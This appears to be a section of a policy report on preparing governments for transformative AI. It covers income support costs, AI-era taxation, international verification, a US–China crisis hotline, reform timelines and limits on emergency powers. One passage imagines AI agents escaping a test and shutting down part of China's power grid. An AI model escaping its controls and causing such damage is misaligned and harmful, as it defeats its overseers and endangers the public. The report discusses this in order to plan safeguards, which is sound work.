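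Suppose AI puts 5% of America's 170 million workers out of work, and the government pays each of them $3,000 a month:

8.5 million × $36,000 = $306 billion a year

Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or around 60% of current federal revenue. If the window is short, the priority is therefore a system that can find and pay people who have lost their jobs. A universal income would probably have to wait until AI has made the economy much richer and governments can tax the gains.

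Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If AI shifts income from wages to company profits, revenue could fall just when more people need help. A government could raise taxes on profits or computing power, but companies might move to countries with lower rates. An international minimum tax on large companies took about eight years to negotiate, from 2013 to 2021, and at least two more to take effect.

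Better payment systems would be useful in many possible futures, including a recession or a pandemic. AI could design a fairer tax later, but a household can't wait two years for money to pay rent. The main risk is that a government could use benefits to control people, which becomes more serious if most citizens depend on them. Clear legal entitlements and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. Trump's March framework for AI legislation includes building an AI-ready workforce, but retraining is of limited use if the new jobs disappear too.

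### International verification and a line to Beijing

An international verification body would check that countries and companies keep agreed limits on AI. As of December 2026, it exists only in proposals and draft treaties. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the IAEA's nuclear inspections cost roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget. It is harder to get rival governments to admit inspectors, and to find ways to check a data centre without learning its secrets. Research on inspection methods can begin now. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

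A crisis channel is far easier to set up. Suppose AI agents from an American company escape a test and shut down part of China's electricity grid. Chinese officials would have hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. The American government would need to reach them, explain what had happened and share enough technical detail to help stop the agents.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line was working ten weeks later. The United States and China already have military communication links, which they could adapt for AI incidents. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement created a procedure for reporting runaway AI.

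A hotline call can go unanswered, as when China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular practice between technical staff could make the hotline more reliable, because officials are more likely to believe people they already know. One side could still use it to lie about an attack, but it could do that without a hotline too.

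### Priorities for two, ten and thirty-five years

The table shows what each reform could plausibly deliver if governments start now. The entries are judgments based on the lead times of similar institutions.

| Reform | Ready in about 2 years | Ready in about 10 years | Ready in about 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | A larger centre, mostly with voluntary access to models | Legal access and experienced staff | A technical base for international inspections |
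| Reporting and whistleblowers | Reports from the largest companies | A long record of accidents and near misses | Shared records across countries |
| Hiring and clearances | A few hundred extra specialists | A stable technical career in government | Senior officials with decades of experience |
| Advice for legislatures | A small expert team | A permanent office with strong oversight skills | The same office, if politicians keep funding it |
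| Auditors and accident investigation | Voluntary audits and a small investigation team | Independent bodies with legal powers | Standards that many countries recognise |
| Power to block models | Emergency orders | A full licensing system, if legislators want one | Licensing coordinated between countries |
| Limits on seizing power | Contract terms, records and approval rules | Statutes and court decisions | Possible constitutional protection |
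| Government use of AI | Low-risk tools and staff training | Redesigned public services | Too uncertain to plan in detail |
| Income support and tax | Emergency payments | New benefits and taxes on AI profits | Possible sharing of income between countries |
| US–China crisis channel | A working channel and joint exercises | Routine technical exchanges | Part of a wider treaty system |
| International verification | Research on inspection methods | Trial inspections and perhaps a limited treaty | An experienced inspectorate |

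Testing, reporting, technical staff, limits on seizing power and the crisis channel are worth starting whether the window is short, medium or long. So are emergency payments, because a government could need them long before AI can do all human work. If engineers are scarce, the testing body should get them first, because reports, emergency orders and calls from Beijing are much less useful if nobody in government can tell a real danger from a false alarm.

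Only the long window, in the last column, allows enough time to develop an experienced global inspectorate or to make the UN Charter reforms that Bess wants. The first stages of both still belong in the earlier columns. This is especially true of inspection research, which would be useful for a quick deal between two countries as well as for a global treaty.

Other entries depend more on one's position. A supporter of a halt would try to get crude international inspections within two years, because ten years may be too late. Thierer would probably leave out licensing, while Winter and Bullock would build the capacity for it before deciding whether to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse would rank limits on seizing power near the top, and Narayanan and Kapoor would spend more on protecting hospitals and power grids. These disagreements are mostly about dangerous models and who should control them,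 so they don't justify delaying a payroll database or a crisis line.

### National or international bodies first?

One reason to start with national reforms is that international inspectors need national agencies to work with. Another is that a government can create an agency without anyone else's consent. But national safety rules may merely slow down the country that adopts them while a rival catches up.

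Lead times favour a small international agreement over a universal one. On the earlier estimate from Ord's forecast, a treaty between the United States and China that takes six years to complete has about a 74% chance of being ready in time, compared with about 40% for a global treaty that takes twenty. If neither were useful until finished, the global treaty would have to be nearly twice as valuable to be the better choice. It might be, since a third country outside a bilateral deal could race ahead. But the two powers could start together and invite others later, as the six founders of the European Community did.

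A government can start talking to a rival before its domestic institutions are finished. It can expand its testing centre this year while a separate group of diplomats sets up the crisis channel. The order matters more for inspections, because neither side will trust inspectors who have never been inside a large data centre.

### Stronger government or stronger checks on it?

In August five Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration treats new AI models unpredictably and judges them by opaque standards, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Yet some of them want the government to have more power over AI. A bill from Schiff, one of the five, would require approval for each advanced model.

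This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a law can give the government a power and also define its limits. Under July's FRONTIER Act, for example, a provisional emergency order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would have required a new finding. A company could have demanded a quick hearing in which the Commerce Secretary had to justify the order, and then gone to court. The Act would also have been the only way for federal officials to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they couldn't have avoided the limits by using another power.

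Safeguards like these could fail in a real emergency. A court might suspend a necessary order because the evidence was classified, or a dangerous model might need more than 90 days of restrictions. Neither problem justifies giving a president unlimited authority, because judges with security clearances could review the evidence and the restrictions could be renewed.

By the veil-of-ignorance argument, the best time to agree on the limits may be before the 2028 election, while neither party knows who will control the White House in 2029.

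### General reform or AI-specific bodies?

Watney argues that AI policy and ordinary government need many of the same things, such as skilled staff, flexible funding and quick decisions. A state that can pay the unemployed promptly or approve a power line in a year should find it easier to manage AI. General reform would therefore be valuable even if transformative AI never came.

General civil service reform is also slow. The US federal government has about two million civilian employees, and changing how it hires all of them could take a decade. Congress could instead give CAISI special hiring rules in one bill. For a two-year window, that exception is clearly better than waiting for the whole civil service to improve. Over ten years or more, such exceptions would accumulate and make government harder to run, so general reform becomes more attractive.

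The US Digital Service shows both the promise and the danger of a small general-purpose team. President Obama created it in 2014, ten months after the disastrous launch of the government's health-insurance website, to bring skilled technologists into agencies. It improved services for veterans, immigrants and others without waiting for civil service reform. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it part of a campaign to cut spending and staff. A president can use such a team for almost any purpose, so the law should limit its mission and its access to data even when its first projects are harmless.
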